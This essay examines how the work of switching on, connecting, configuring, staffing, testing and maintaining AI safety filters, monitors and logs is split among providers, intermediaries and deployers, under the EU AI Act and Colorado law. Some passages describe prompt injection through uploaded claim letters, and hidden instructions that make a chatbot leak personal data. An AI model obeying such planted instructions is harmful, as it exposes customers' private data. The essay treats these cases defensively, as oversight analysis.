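# Who finishes the safety tools that AI providers supply to deployers

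## The tools providers supply and what remains to be done

Companies that develop large AI models usually also supply safety tools, software meant to reduce the harm a model does when other organisations use it. A *filter* checks a single input or output and blocks, changes or labels it. A *monitor* checks activity over time for signs of harm and raises alerts. A *log* is a stored record of what the system received, produced and did. Some of these tools run from the first day with no further work. Many others protect nobody until someone turns them on, connects them, configures them for the particular use, responds to their alerts and tests them, and it is often unclear whose job that is.

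The *provider* develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. Between them there is often an *intermediary*, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a software vendor that builds it into a product. Statutes define these roles differently. The EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, separates the provider of a model from the provider of a system built on it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a deployer often has fewer people and less technical skill than the company that developed the model, yet the deployer adapts the model to the settings where harm occurs. No single party controls the whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while the parties downstream know more about the use. The company that understands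 the tool is therefore usually not the one that understands the job it has to do.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer lets customers chat with an assistant on its website and in its phone app. One company developed the assistant's model, and a cloud company hosts it. The assistant handles 100,000 messages a day, 80,000 from the website and 20,000 from the app. It can open claims files, which hold medical reports, bank details and photographs of wrecked cars.

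The insurer has one filter, one monitor and one log. The filter checks each message and reply. It should, for example, block a reply that encourages a distressed customer to harm himself. The monitor counts how many claims files the assistant opens for each customer account and raises an alert when an account reaches thirty in an hour. Checking messages one at a time could not reveal this pattern, because each request looks ordinary on its own. The log stores every message, reply and opened file so that someone can reconstruct a conversation after a complaint. The monitor takes its counts from the log.

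### Three forms of delivery

How much work the insurer still has to do depends first on the form in which each tool arrives.

Some tools come built in and switched on. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for companies whose software calls Google's Gemini models, describes protections that always block core harms, such as content that endangers children, and that no customer can adjust. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* cover all the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, except the Whisper models, which turn speech into text. The weakness of built-in tools is that the deployer has nothing to do, and so has little reason to find out what they don't cover. If the insurer adds a voice line and transcribes calls with Whisper, the default filter does not cover the transcription, and any protection for the caller begins only when the text reaches the next model. Microsoft's *Model catalog content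 safety* also notes that content filtering is not available for certain model types.

Other tools are built in but turned off, or turned on at a level the deployer can change. Google supplies adjustable filters alongside the fixed protections in Gemini, but leaves them off by default because it considers the model safe enough by itself for most uses. A deployer may correctly hear that Gemini "has safety filters" and still be running without the ones he has in mind. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes a log of model calls in its Bedrock hosting service, but *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that the log is off by default. A practical reason is that the customer must first set up storage for it.

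The third form is a separate component that the deployer must build into its own application. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI released a safety classifier (a model that sorts content into allowed and not allowed) as open weights, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the classifier's conclusions. To get any protection from it, the insurer would have to run it, send it every message, and write the code that acts on the answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* also warns that developers and enterprises that download the main model instead of renting it will in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into the hosted service. An insurer that moved to a downloaded model to save money could lose its filter without anyone turning it off.

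A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "filter" alone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four large suppliers and finds four different arrangements: AWS sells a configurable layer, Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free checking service that the customer's software has to call, and Google gives the customer a threshold for each category of harm. A buyer that changes supplier can go from doing none of the work on a tool to doing all of it.

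Providers arguably should switch on safeguards against some harms themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that limits on reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content work more reliably in the model than in overlapping safeguards that every downstream developer builds again. For other harms, the right setting depends on the use. Google gives the example of a video game, whose dialogue may reasonably contain more content that rates as dangerous. For the insurer, a description of a fatal crash is violent text but also a proper insurance claim, while a general filter for violence or hate would miss a polite reply containing a neighbour's bank details. The provider cannot know from outside that the insurer should accept the first and block the second.

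### Six steps to completion

*Completion* means all the steps that make a supplied tool effective: switching it on, connecting it, configuring it, staffing it, testing it and maintaining it. Much of this work remains when a provider supplies a tool. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including filters and request logs, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. He adds that the rating covers only whether the technology is available, and that it holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user is not too capable an adversary.

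**Switch on.** A tool does nothing until someone switches it on, and there is usually no sign that it is off. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, when a customer sets the filter for Google's models to OFF, there is no automated blocking and the reply comes back without metadata. To detect this, the insurer's software would have to check for the missing field. If the log is off, the insurer has no record of its own for those days, and switching the log on later does not recover the missing records.

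**The deployer still has to connect every route the traffic takes.** The Bedrock log covers one account in one region, and AWS says it captures only calls through one endpoint (the network address where software sends requests). Suppose the insurer's website uses that endpoint, but a contractor built the phone app on another. The log then grows by 80,000 messages a day and appears to be working, while 20,000 go unrecorded. The monitor misses them too, because it counts from the log.

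Content also moves between parts of the system. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points at which its filters can check an agent (a model that acts through other software): the user's message, the request the agent sends to the other software, what that software sends back, and the final reply. The two middle points go unchecked unless the customer's configuration includes them. The insurer's claims files reach the assistant in what the other software sends back. A claimant could upload a letter containing instructions aimed at the assistant, and a filter on customers' messages would not check it. Protection on the underlying model wouldn't catch the letter either, because in Microsoft's design an agent's own configuration completely overrides the model's.

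A supplied tool still has to be set for its particular use. Otherwise it works, but with someone else's definition of harm. The insurer's filter might block crash reports and let bank details through. If it wrongly flags even 1% of harmless messages, that is about 1,000 messages a day, and someone in customer service will soon ask for it to be made less sensitive. The monitor's limit of thirty files an hour is also hard to set. A broker who handles claims may reach it every morning, but a limit high enough to avoid flagging brokers may never catch a thief.

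Deployers need to assign staff to respond to a monitor's alerts. If the alerts go to the mailbox of an engineer who has left the company, the harm continues even though the monitor detected it. Filters also need staff, though this is less obvious. Blocking a message from a suicidal customer prevents a bad reply, but someone still has to call him.

**Test.** The insurer can send a message that the filter should block, or have a test account open thirty-one files, and see whether the block, the alert and the log entry appear. Reading the settings page is not enough, because a check can be listed there without working. Some of Microsoft's newer checks, still in preview, do not yet work for agents. A customer can add one to a configuration and apply the configuration to an agent, but Microsoft states that the check will not take effect.

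A finished installation needs maintenance when the insurer adds a route, the provider replaces a model, or a supplier withdraws a tool. OpenAI's Evals platform, on which customers could run their own tests of a model, was due to become read-only on October 31, 2026 and to shut on November 30, according to Ansari. If an insurer ran its monthly filter test there and nobody moved it, the filter would keep running in December without being tested.

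### Why an unfinished tool goes unnoticed

Most of these omissions cause no trouble on the day someone makes them. Safety researchers have studied such weaknesses for decades, above all James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures have an immediate bad effect and usually come from people at the controls. Latent failures can have no consequences for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger. They mostly start with people far from the controls, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

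In the insurer's case, the unlogged phone app is a latent hazard. It might do no harm for a year, until a faulty update lets any account open any customer's file and someone with a stolen login finds out. The monitor would raise an alert at the thirtieth file opened on the website, but it can't count files opened in the app because those aren't logged.

An industry body identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear power plants from 1983 and 1984. By Reason's reading, only about 8% of them began with the operators, and most came from maintenance or management decisions. Maintenance was also prominent in two other studies, where the largest category of human problems was omission, meaning that someone failed to carry out a necessary action. Nuclear plants in the 1980s differ greatly from chat assistants, so the percentages do not carry over. But a missing step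 in a safety tool is the same kind of omission, so the finding is at least a reason to look for missing steps first.

A decade later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) gave the idea its best-known image. It compares the many protective layers of a well-defended system to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, shut and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because an accident requires holes in many slices to line up.

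Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 100,000 daily messages would draw a harmful reply if unchecked. A filter that catches 90 of them leaves ten. If the monitor brings eight of those ten to somebody's attention, two a day go unnoticed. Without the monitor, all ten go unnoticed, though customers see no difference and the filter's own figures stay the same. Without the log, the monitor can't work either, and when one of the ten customers complains, nobody can reconstruct what the assistant told her.

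That last case also shows where the Swiss cheese model fits badly. A tool that nobody switched on is a hole that stays open, whereas in the usual reading, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* spells out, holes open and close at random. The slices also don't fail independently here, because the monitor depends on the log, and a small team with a launch date to meet will probably leave more than one tool unfinished. Multiplying the failure rates of three tools as if they were independent therefore gives a much too low estimate of the chance that all three fail.

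The layers also hide one another's failures. Reason observed in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it, and that feedback from safety work is intermittent and often deceptive, while feedback from production is quick and clear. The insurer would learn within hours if its filter blocked too many customers, because they would call, but no one would call if it blocked too few. In the later paper, Reason borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event". People keep the system safe through constant small adjustments, and the only visible result is that nothing happens, which is also what they would see for a while if the adjustments stopped.

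If the insurer's monitor would raise one alert a month on average when working, at unpredictable times, the chance of a full week without an alert is $e^{-7/30}$, about 79%. A monitor that nobody connected never raises an alert, so a quiet week is almost no help in telling the two apart. The chance that a working monitor stays silent falls to 5% only after about 90 days. If it averaged ten alerts a day, one silent day would be enough reason to investigate. Silence is therefore least informative for monitors that watch for rare events, which include some of the worst harms.

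Reason wrote that managers faced with a bad safety record often blame careless operators and cite the safety devices they have installed. "We have a filter, a monitor and a log" is a list of this kind, and it would be true of the insurer whether it had completed all six steps or none of them.

Reason called his own metaphor of latent failures as "resident pathogens" too vague to be a workable theory, and said that it would fail if people could identify such failures only after an accident. Identifying them beforehand is easier for safety tools than it was for reactors and ferries. Anyone with the right access can check on an ordinary working day whether the insurer's log has been recording, who receives the monitor's alerts, and whether a test message from the phone app arrives where it should.

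## What the law requires of each party

Whether anyone has a legal duty to make those checks depends on where the system operates and what people use it for. The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides much of the work between providers and deployers, but its detailed rules cover only systems it classes as *high-risk*. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Other systems are high-risk because their uses are listed in Annex III. These uses include managing workers, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

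### The insurer's two systems

The insurer's service chat is normally not high-risk, because answering customers' questions and opening claims files are not on the Annex III list. Suppose the insurer also sells health policies in the EU and uses a second AI system to set 2,000 premiums a day for them. That pricing system is high-risk.

The Act requires little for the chat. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, since 2 August 2026 the provider of a system that talks to people has had to make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. A company also counts as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so the insurer probably has to give this notice even though another company developed the model. Article 4, in its 2026 wording, requires providers and deployers of all AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not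 to guarantee any particular level. Neither rule mentions filters, monitors or logs. The insurer's log is missing 20,000 app messages a day, which would not break any of the Act's rules on logs, although data protection or insurance law might require some record of them.

A system's risk classification depends on how it is used, so it can change even if the software doesn't. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the draft guidelines cover connected systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the insurer's chat started asking customers about their illnesses and passing the answers to the pricing system, the insurer could no longer safely treat the chat as a separate, low-risk product.

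### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

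Many guides still give the old date of August 2026. For example, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the consultant Abhishek Sharma told companies to plan for 2 August 2026 unless the law changed. The law has since changed, and the piece now carries an editor's note about the political agreement on the new dates.

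The insurer's pricing system therefore has until December 2027 to comply, and possibly longer. The Omnibus clarifies a grace period for systems with at least one unit lawfully on the market before that date. The provider can keep supplying the same type and model without additional obligations until its design changes significantly. A pricing system first sold in 2026 could stay outside the rules for years, which gives its provider a reason to postpone a redesign, including one that would add a better log.

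### From the vendor's design to the insurer's staff

Suppose a software vendor builds the pricing system on another company's *general-purpose model*, a model that can serve many different tasks, and sells the system under its own name. The vendor is the provider of this system under the Act, and the insurer is the deployer.

Article 12 requires the vendor to design a high-risk system to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The vendor of the pricing system therefore has to work out which events are relevant, and could record each premium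 without the medical facts that the model used to set it.

The article also concerns what the system can do, and its wording leaves unclear whether anyone must turn the log on. A vendor could ship the pricing system with its log off by default, as AWS does with the Bedrock log, and argue that the system technically allows recording. A regulator might answer that recording over a system's lifetime isn't automatic if someone has to start it.

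Even a log that runs from the first day may omit important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that ordinary logs record inputs, outputs, times and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. The insurer's log might show that an underwriter approved a premium but not whether she looked at it. The paper concludes that such logs fall short of Article 12 where people and AI work together. That is a demanding reading, since Article 12 prescribes almost no contents, but the usual log does have this limit.

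Article 13 requires the vendor to supply *instructions for use*, which tell the deployer how to operate the system. They must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information and cover the human oversight measures, any necessary maintenance and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Under Article 14(3), a provider may build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the vendor could program the pricing system to hold any premium more than three times the applicant's last one until a person releases it. It could also tell the insurer to have an underwriter review fifty ordinary premiums every week. The hold comes with the software, but the weekly review will happen only if the insurer gives someone time to do it.

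*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out the insurer's own duties. The insurer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that following them may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and report the risk. It must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

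Article 26 spells out only one of the six steps to completion, the staffing. It does not explicitly require a deployer to switch on a log, connect a second sales channel, adjust a limit or send a test case. Those steps become the insurer's duty mainly when the vendor writes them into the instructions. If the vendor leaves one out, the insurer can follow every instruction and still run a pricing system with an unconnected monitor.

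### Steps that can fall to nobody

Suppose the instructions tell the insurer to "monitor outputs regularly". The insurer checks a chart of average premiums once a month and believes it has complied, but the vendor expected a daily comparison between groups of applicants. The instruction arguably isn't clear or complete, in which case the vendor has broken Article 13 and the gap comes from its failure to comply rather than from the law. That may later settle who was at fault, but in the meantime nobody is making the comparison, and neither company has reason to think anything is missing.

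Insurers may have even less reason to check the monitor. A deployer that is a financial institution subject to governance rules under EU financial services law meets the Act's monitoring duty by following those rules. EU insurance law contains such rules, so insurers probably qualify. The provision avoids making companies do the same work twice. But it is much less certain how far general rules on committees and risk management oblige anyone to check a particular monitor.

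Sharma, a consultant who has assessed the readiness of about a dozen client organisations, says they commonly conclude "That is the vendor's job" after seeing how much the Act requires of providers. Most of the mid-sized companies had a data retention policy, but often had no proof that it covered the AI systems in question or that anybody knew how to retrieve the logs. When he asked at what threshold they would suspend a system, often nobody answered. This is one consultant's experience rather than a survey, but the omissions he describes are the kind that the six steps would predict.

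The log rule has a gap too. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, also for at least six months, but only logs under their control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, shows the same condition in the Act's general list of provider duties ("when under their control"). Article 26 applies it to the deployer's duty as well. If neither party controls the logs, neither has to keep them.

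When an intermediary runs the system, the logs may be held by a firm that is neither the provider nor the deployer. Suppose an insurer hires an integrator, a firm that fits software into a customer's business, to run its pricing system in the integrator's own cloud account. The integrator isn't the provider, because it has neither put its name on the system nor modified it, and it isn't the deployer, because it doesn't use the system under its own authority. The vendor that supplied the software cannot see into the account, and the insurer receives only the finished premiums. Only the integrator holds the logs, and it deletes them after thirty days to save storage. At 2,000 premiums a day, six months of logs would cover about 365,000 premiums, but the integrator has only the latest 60,000. If an applicant complains about her premium in the fourth month, nobody can reconstruct it.

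The insurer remains the deployer however much of the technical work it hands to others, although it may have to keep fewer logs as it hands over more. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's final guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, which say that being a deployer depends on responsibility for the decision to use a system and "does not necessarily require technical control". Those guidelines concern chatbots and labels on AI-generated content, but the Act has a single definition of a deployer.

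A good counterargument is that the Act doesn't define "control" for this purpose, so a court could decide that an insurer controls any log it has a contractual right to obtain. The gap would then close as soon as the insurer asked for such a right. An insurer that never asked would still lack its logs, and would arguably have a lighter duty as a result.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives a more optimistic analysis of the Act. It distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners who train a model further, integrators who build it into a system, and deployers. Teichmann argues that duties should go, and under the Act largely do go, to whoever has control, can foresee the harm, benefits from the system and is capable of acting. The weekly review of premiums fits this well, because the insurer knows its applicants and employs the underwriters. He concludes that no party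 can escape responsibility "by pointing fingers", and for doubtful cases he suggests asking who controls the matter and who is capable of dealing with it. In the example of the deleted logs, the integrator meets both tests, but the Act gives it no duty to keep the logs. Teichmann's integrator usually becomes the provider of a new system, while this one only runs somebody else's. His principles are therefore a good guide to what the insurer should put in its contract, but they don't show that the Act already imposes those duties.

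### Contracts, and deployers who become providers

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools, services or components must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The vendor therefore needs such an agreement with the company that developed the model. The rule does not mention agreements between a provider and a deployer, or between a deployer and an integrator it has hired, which is where the logs disappear in the pricing example.

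The article also exempts free and open-source tools, unless they are general-purpose models. A vendor that builds an open-source filter into the pricing system therefore has no right under this article to help from the filter's developers. A downloadable safety classifier made from a general-purpose model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, could arguably count as either an exempt tool or a general-purpose model.

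Article 25 also makes a deployer a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a smaller insurer that buys a finished service chat and lets it set health premiums takes on all the provider's duties, including the design of the log and the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before use. The company that sold the chat must cooperate, which under the Omnibus includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The seller owes none of this if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system, so the insurer could have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to perform them.

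A cautious deployer may also wonder whether it could become a provider by completing a safety tool. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Setting a monitor's limit within the vendor's documented range should not count, because the vendor planned for it, but switching off the hold on unusual premiums might. Many ordinary adjustments fall between these two, and an insurer that fears becoming a provider may leave a badly set tool alone.

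Official guidance on this is still pending. The Brussels think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission had published draft guidelines on 19 May, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that these cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the resulting obligations for later. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that they are not strictly binding, though they will influence regulators. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance and a voluntary template on providers' monitoring after sale, three months before the duties begin for the pricing system. The AI Office may, but need not, also recommend model contract terms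 for providers and their suppliers. Teichmann goes further, proposing standard clauses that would oblige model providers to warn their customers of newly discovered risks, and a technical standard for which events to log and how long to keep the logs.

### What model providers owe the firms that build on them

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties that apply whether or not anyone uses the model for something high-risk. Under Article 53, they must give companies that intend to build the model into an AI system enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. The minimum, set out in Annex XII, includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the technical means needed for integration, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data.

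The vendor of the pricing system has a right to this information, but the insurer, which only uses that system, does not. The insurer does have that right for its service chat, because it had the assistant built on the model and so counts as a company that integrates it. But Annex XII does not specifically require providers to list the model's filters, their default settings, or the kinds of traffic they miss. A provider could supply everything Annex XII requires without telling the insurer that the filter does not check uploaded letters.

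Article 53 also exempts most free and open-source models from this duty. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which are so capable or widely used that their failures could cause large-scale harm. An insurer that moved to a downloaded model could therefore lose its right to Annex XII information along with the hosted safeguards, though open models often come with public documentation anyway. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a voluntary EU code under which providers of models with systemic risk allocate responsibility for managing that risk to particular people in their own organisation, but not to anyone outside it.

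One rule in the Omnibus gives the provider much more of the responsibility for safety tools. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images must have reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The preamble's examples include prompt filters, content classifiers and tools for detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, not by using a poorly protected system for lawful work or by producing such an image accidentally. Because these images are harmful in every deployment, the provider can set the safeguards without knowing the deployer's business.

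### Colorado's narrower division

Teichmann finds that primary legal responsibility in the United States falls on deployers, who then press their vendors for documentation and indemnities by contract. Colorado's 2024 AI act would instead have imposed a duty of care on both developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect, but Teichmann's article, from the following month, still cites it as an example of expanding state law.

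Colorado's replacement AI law, SB 26-189, covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Developers must give deployers technical documentation. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, from the news site Particle.news, reports that deployers must notify people before using the technology, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language and offer meaningful human review. The attorney general must write the detailed rules.

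The law covers insurance, so if the insurer also priced health policies in Colorado, its pricing system would probably fall under the law, while a chatbot that only answers questions would not. The three-year requirement for keeping records is six times the EU's minimum for logs, but the records concern individual decisions. The repealed act would have required deployers to run a risk management programme, and someone running one might have asked whether the pricing system's monitor was connected. Under the new law, the insurer can send every notice, keep every record and explain every premium without anyone having to check the monitor.

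## Assigning every step to a named party

The AI Act and Colorado's new law both leave most of the six steps unassigned, so the companies involved have to divide them by agreement. They often start with a *shared responsibility model*, which lists the supplier's tasks and the customer's tasks.

### Shared responsibility models

Cloud companies introduced these models for customers who had begun to rent computers instead of buying them. AWS distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which it handles, from security "in" the cloud, which the customer handles. The dividing line depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare machines (*infrastructure as a service*) installs and updates its own software. On a *platform as a service*, the cloud company also runs the tools the customer uses to build an application. With *software as a service*, the cloud company runs the finished application,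 and the customer mainly manages its own users and data. Some work stays with the customer in every arrangement. Many customers of well-run cloud companies have exposed private files by leaving a storage folder open to the public.

Microsoft applies the same idea to AI. Its scheme has three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application people use to reach it, and how they use it. A customer that buys ready-made software, such as a Microsoft Copilot assistant, has the least to do. A customer that builds an application on Microsoft's platform gets a built-in safety system for the model, but the application needs its own to inspect what passes between the model, plugins and data sources. Microsoft advises companies to start with ready-made software, to use the platform only if that software does not meet their needs, and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise.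 This is sensible advice for a company with few specialists, though it also favours products that Microsoft sells.

The model does little to settle who is responsible for the insurer's three tools. Microsoft writes that an application safety system "must be built", and suggests its own content-checking service as one way for customers to do this. The written guidance does not mention logs or who should read an alert. An accompanying diagram divides areas of responsibility by type of deployment, but these areas are much broader than individual steps. Microsoft's general rule is that security duties usually lie with whoever performs the task, which doesn't determine who is responsible when nobody has taken the task on.

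The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, published a more detailed scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, in May 2026. It has five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and eight roles, including model provider, platform provider, application developer and the people who govern AI in the deploying organisation. One company can hold several roles. The central principle is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party", though other parties may be responsible for the component or support it. In the usual management sense, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result.

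In CoSAI's best illustration, which resembles the insurer's problem with uploaded letters, an attacker's hidden instructions get past a chatbot's safeguards and make it reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such instructions and for documenting it, and the platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is accountable for the application's own safeguards and for limiting which data the chatbot can reach. The deploying organisation must have classified the data and prepared a response to incidents. Each party therefore has something specific to fix, even when another party also made a mistake.

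The framework is less clear about who finishes a filter. One table makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the deploying organisation responsible for it. The application developer's role also includes output filtering, and another table makes that developer accountable for "application safety systems". These entries may refer to different filters, since a model, a platform and an application can each have one. But if the insurer's filter blocks crash reports, the insurer can't tell from the tables who has to adjust it. If it's the model provider, that company would be accountable for a setting it may never have seen.

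CoSAI comes closer to naming someone responsible for monitors. An example table lists five levels of intervention for AI agents, each with a trigger, a response time and a person in authority. A safety violation, for instance, calls for an immediate halt by an incident commander. The table does not assign anyone to make sure the alert reaches the commander. For logs, the platform provider must let customers control how long they keep them, and the deploying organisation must decide whether retention rules apply. No entry makes anyone responsible for switching the log on or checking that it covers both the website and the app.

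CoSAI's summary of cloud arrangements seems to break its own principle. When a customer runs everything on rented machines, CoSAI labels the application layer "customer-owned", which it defines as full accountability for the customer and no default controls from the provider. It also labels the same layer "provider-managed", meaning that the provider owns and operates it. Each label probably describes only the named party's share of the layer, but readers have to work out where one share ends and the other begins.

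ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist, proposes a simpler allocation in an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit. She compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform that resells the model to a dealer, and the customer to a driver. She assigns content filtering, usage monitoring and audit logging to platforms that act as integrators. This makes clear who is responsible for each tool as a whole, but even a diligent platform can't decide how many claims files a broker should open in an hour.

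Microsoft's model and CoSAI's framework therefore deal much more with responsibility in general than with who finishes the safety tools. CoSAI does provide a procedure for working out the details. A company spends the first 30 days listing its AI systems and suppliers and looking for places where responsibility is unclear, then 90 days writing the division of responsibility into contracts and rehearsing its response to incidents. The framework sets no consequences for a party that fails to do its part, and CoSAI tells companies to deal with that in their contracts.

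### Who should finish a tool

The strongest reason to give the work to the provider is that the provider can do it once for everybody. Suppose 2,000 companies use the same filter and someone discovers a phrase that gets past it. The provider might need 40 hours to fix the filter. If each customer instead spent five hours writing its own fix, the total would be 10,000 hours, and the slowest customers would stay exposed for months. The provider also knows how the filter works, and it can set a safe default that protects the many customers who never open the settings page.

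The same reach means the provider's mistakes do more harm. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that a fault in one supplier's AI service passes into every application built on it, and that customers may notice only when something behaves unexpectedly. A default that treats violent text as harmful would block crash reports at every insurer among the 2,000 customers. Some insurers would probably turn off the whole filter, including the parts that worked.

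The deployer's advantage is that it knows how the assistant is used. The insurer knows, for instance, that one customer account belongs to a broker with 300 clients, and which team can phone someone in distress at midnight. It also chose to offer the assistant to its customers and earns money from it.

But a deployer can only act on risks it knows about. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why it may not know. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may be unaware that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining several suppliers' products, in which case it appears only once the system is in use. A small insurer that receives a filter with no list of what the filter misses can't finish it, however well the insurer knows its customers.

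Legal scholars can avoid choosing between the two in advance by giving the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The American scholar Guido Calabresi popularised this idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes something similar for AI. It would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but the organisation using the system would remain primarily responsible.

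This test is hard to apply because somebody has to compare the companies' costs, and each company knows only its own. The provider can say that the insurer could easily check its uploads, the insurer can say that the provider could easily have checked them by default, and both may be right. The costs also depend on what the companies tell each other. Testing the filter might take the insurer three weeks from scratch, but one day if the provider sent it a set of test messages.

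These arguments conflict less when applied to single steps instead of whole tools. The provider can most cheaply switch on and repair a filter against material that is harmful everywhere. The insurer can most cheaply set a limit for brokers and staff the night shift, which the provider could not do at any reasonable price. Connecting and testing are harder to assign, because the provider knows what the tool needs to receive and the deployer knows where its traffic goes. Companies should spend most of their negotiating time on those two steps.

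### How steps disappear between organisations

Research on AI developers suggests that when a step has no obvious owner, people will usually assume it is someone else's job. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The interviewees readily acknowledged that their systems could cause harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as a job for someone outside their own team.

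One engineer had used existing components to build demonstrations of machine translation. He did not take full responsibility for the components because others had made them, and he thought the client deploying the service had final responsibility. He also assumed that the next engineer would know about bias in translations. A filter's developer could just as reasonably assume that the insurer's engineers know the filter skips uploaded letters. Another interviewee, who had to complete a privacy questionnaire, found that his team could not say how its stored data was secured, because that depended on IT support. A researcher who talked to customers left the ethics assessment to software engineers because it was not his role, although he suspected that someone with his knowledge might do it better.

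Widder and Nafus trace much of this to *modularity*, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it also lets each team treat everything outside its own part as out of scope. The study is limited because its participants came partly through personal contacts, all but one identified as men, and the questions were about harm in general rather than filters or logs. It explains how competent people come to leave a step undone, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

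The study offers three remedies. Companies could keep the modules and let each firm add the flaws it knows about to a document that travels with the software. They could strengthen the connections between modules, for instance through contracts and by having customers question their suppliers. Or they could give up modularity and develop each system together with the people it will affect. An insurer buying a standard filter could use the travelling document and a contract, but the third remedy would be far too slow. Providers can also make some uses harder without controlling every use. One participant's team, for example, had removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a tool for identifying people.

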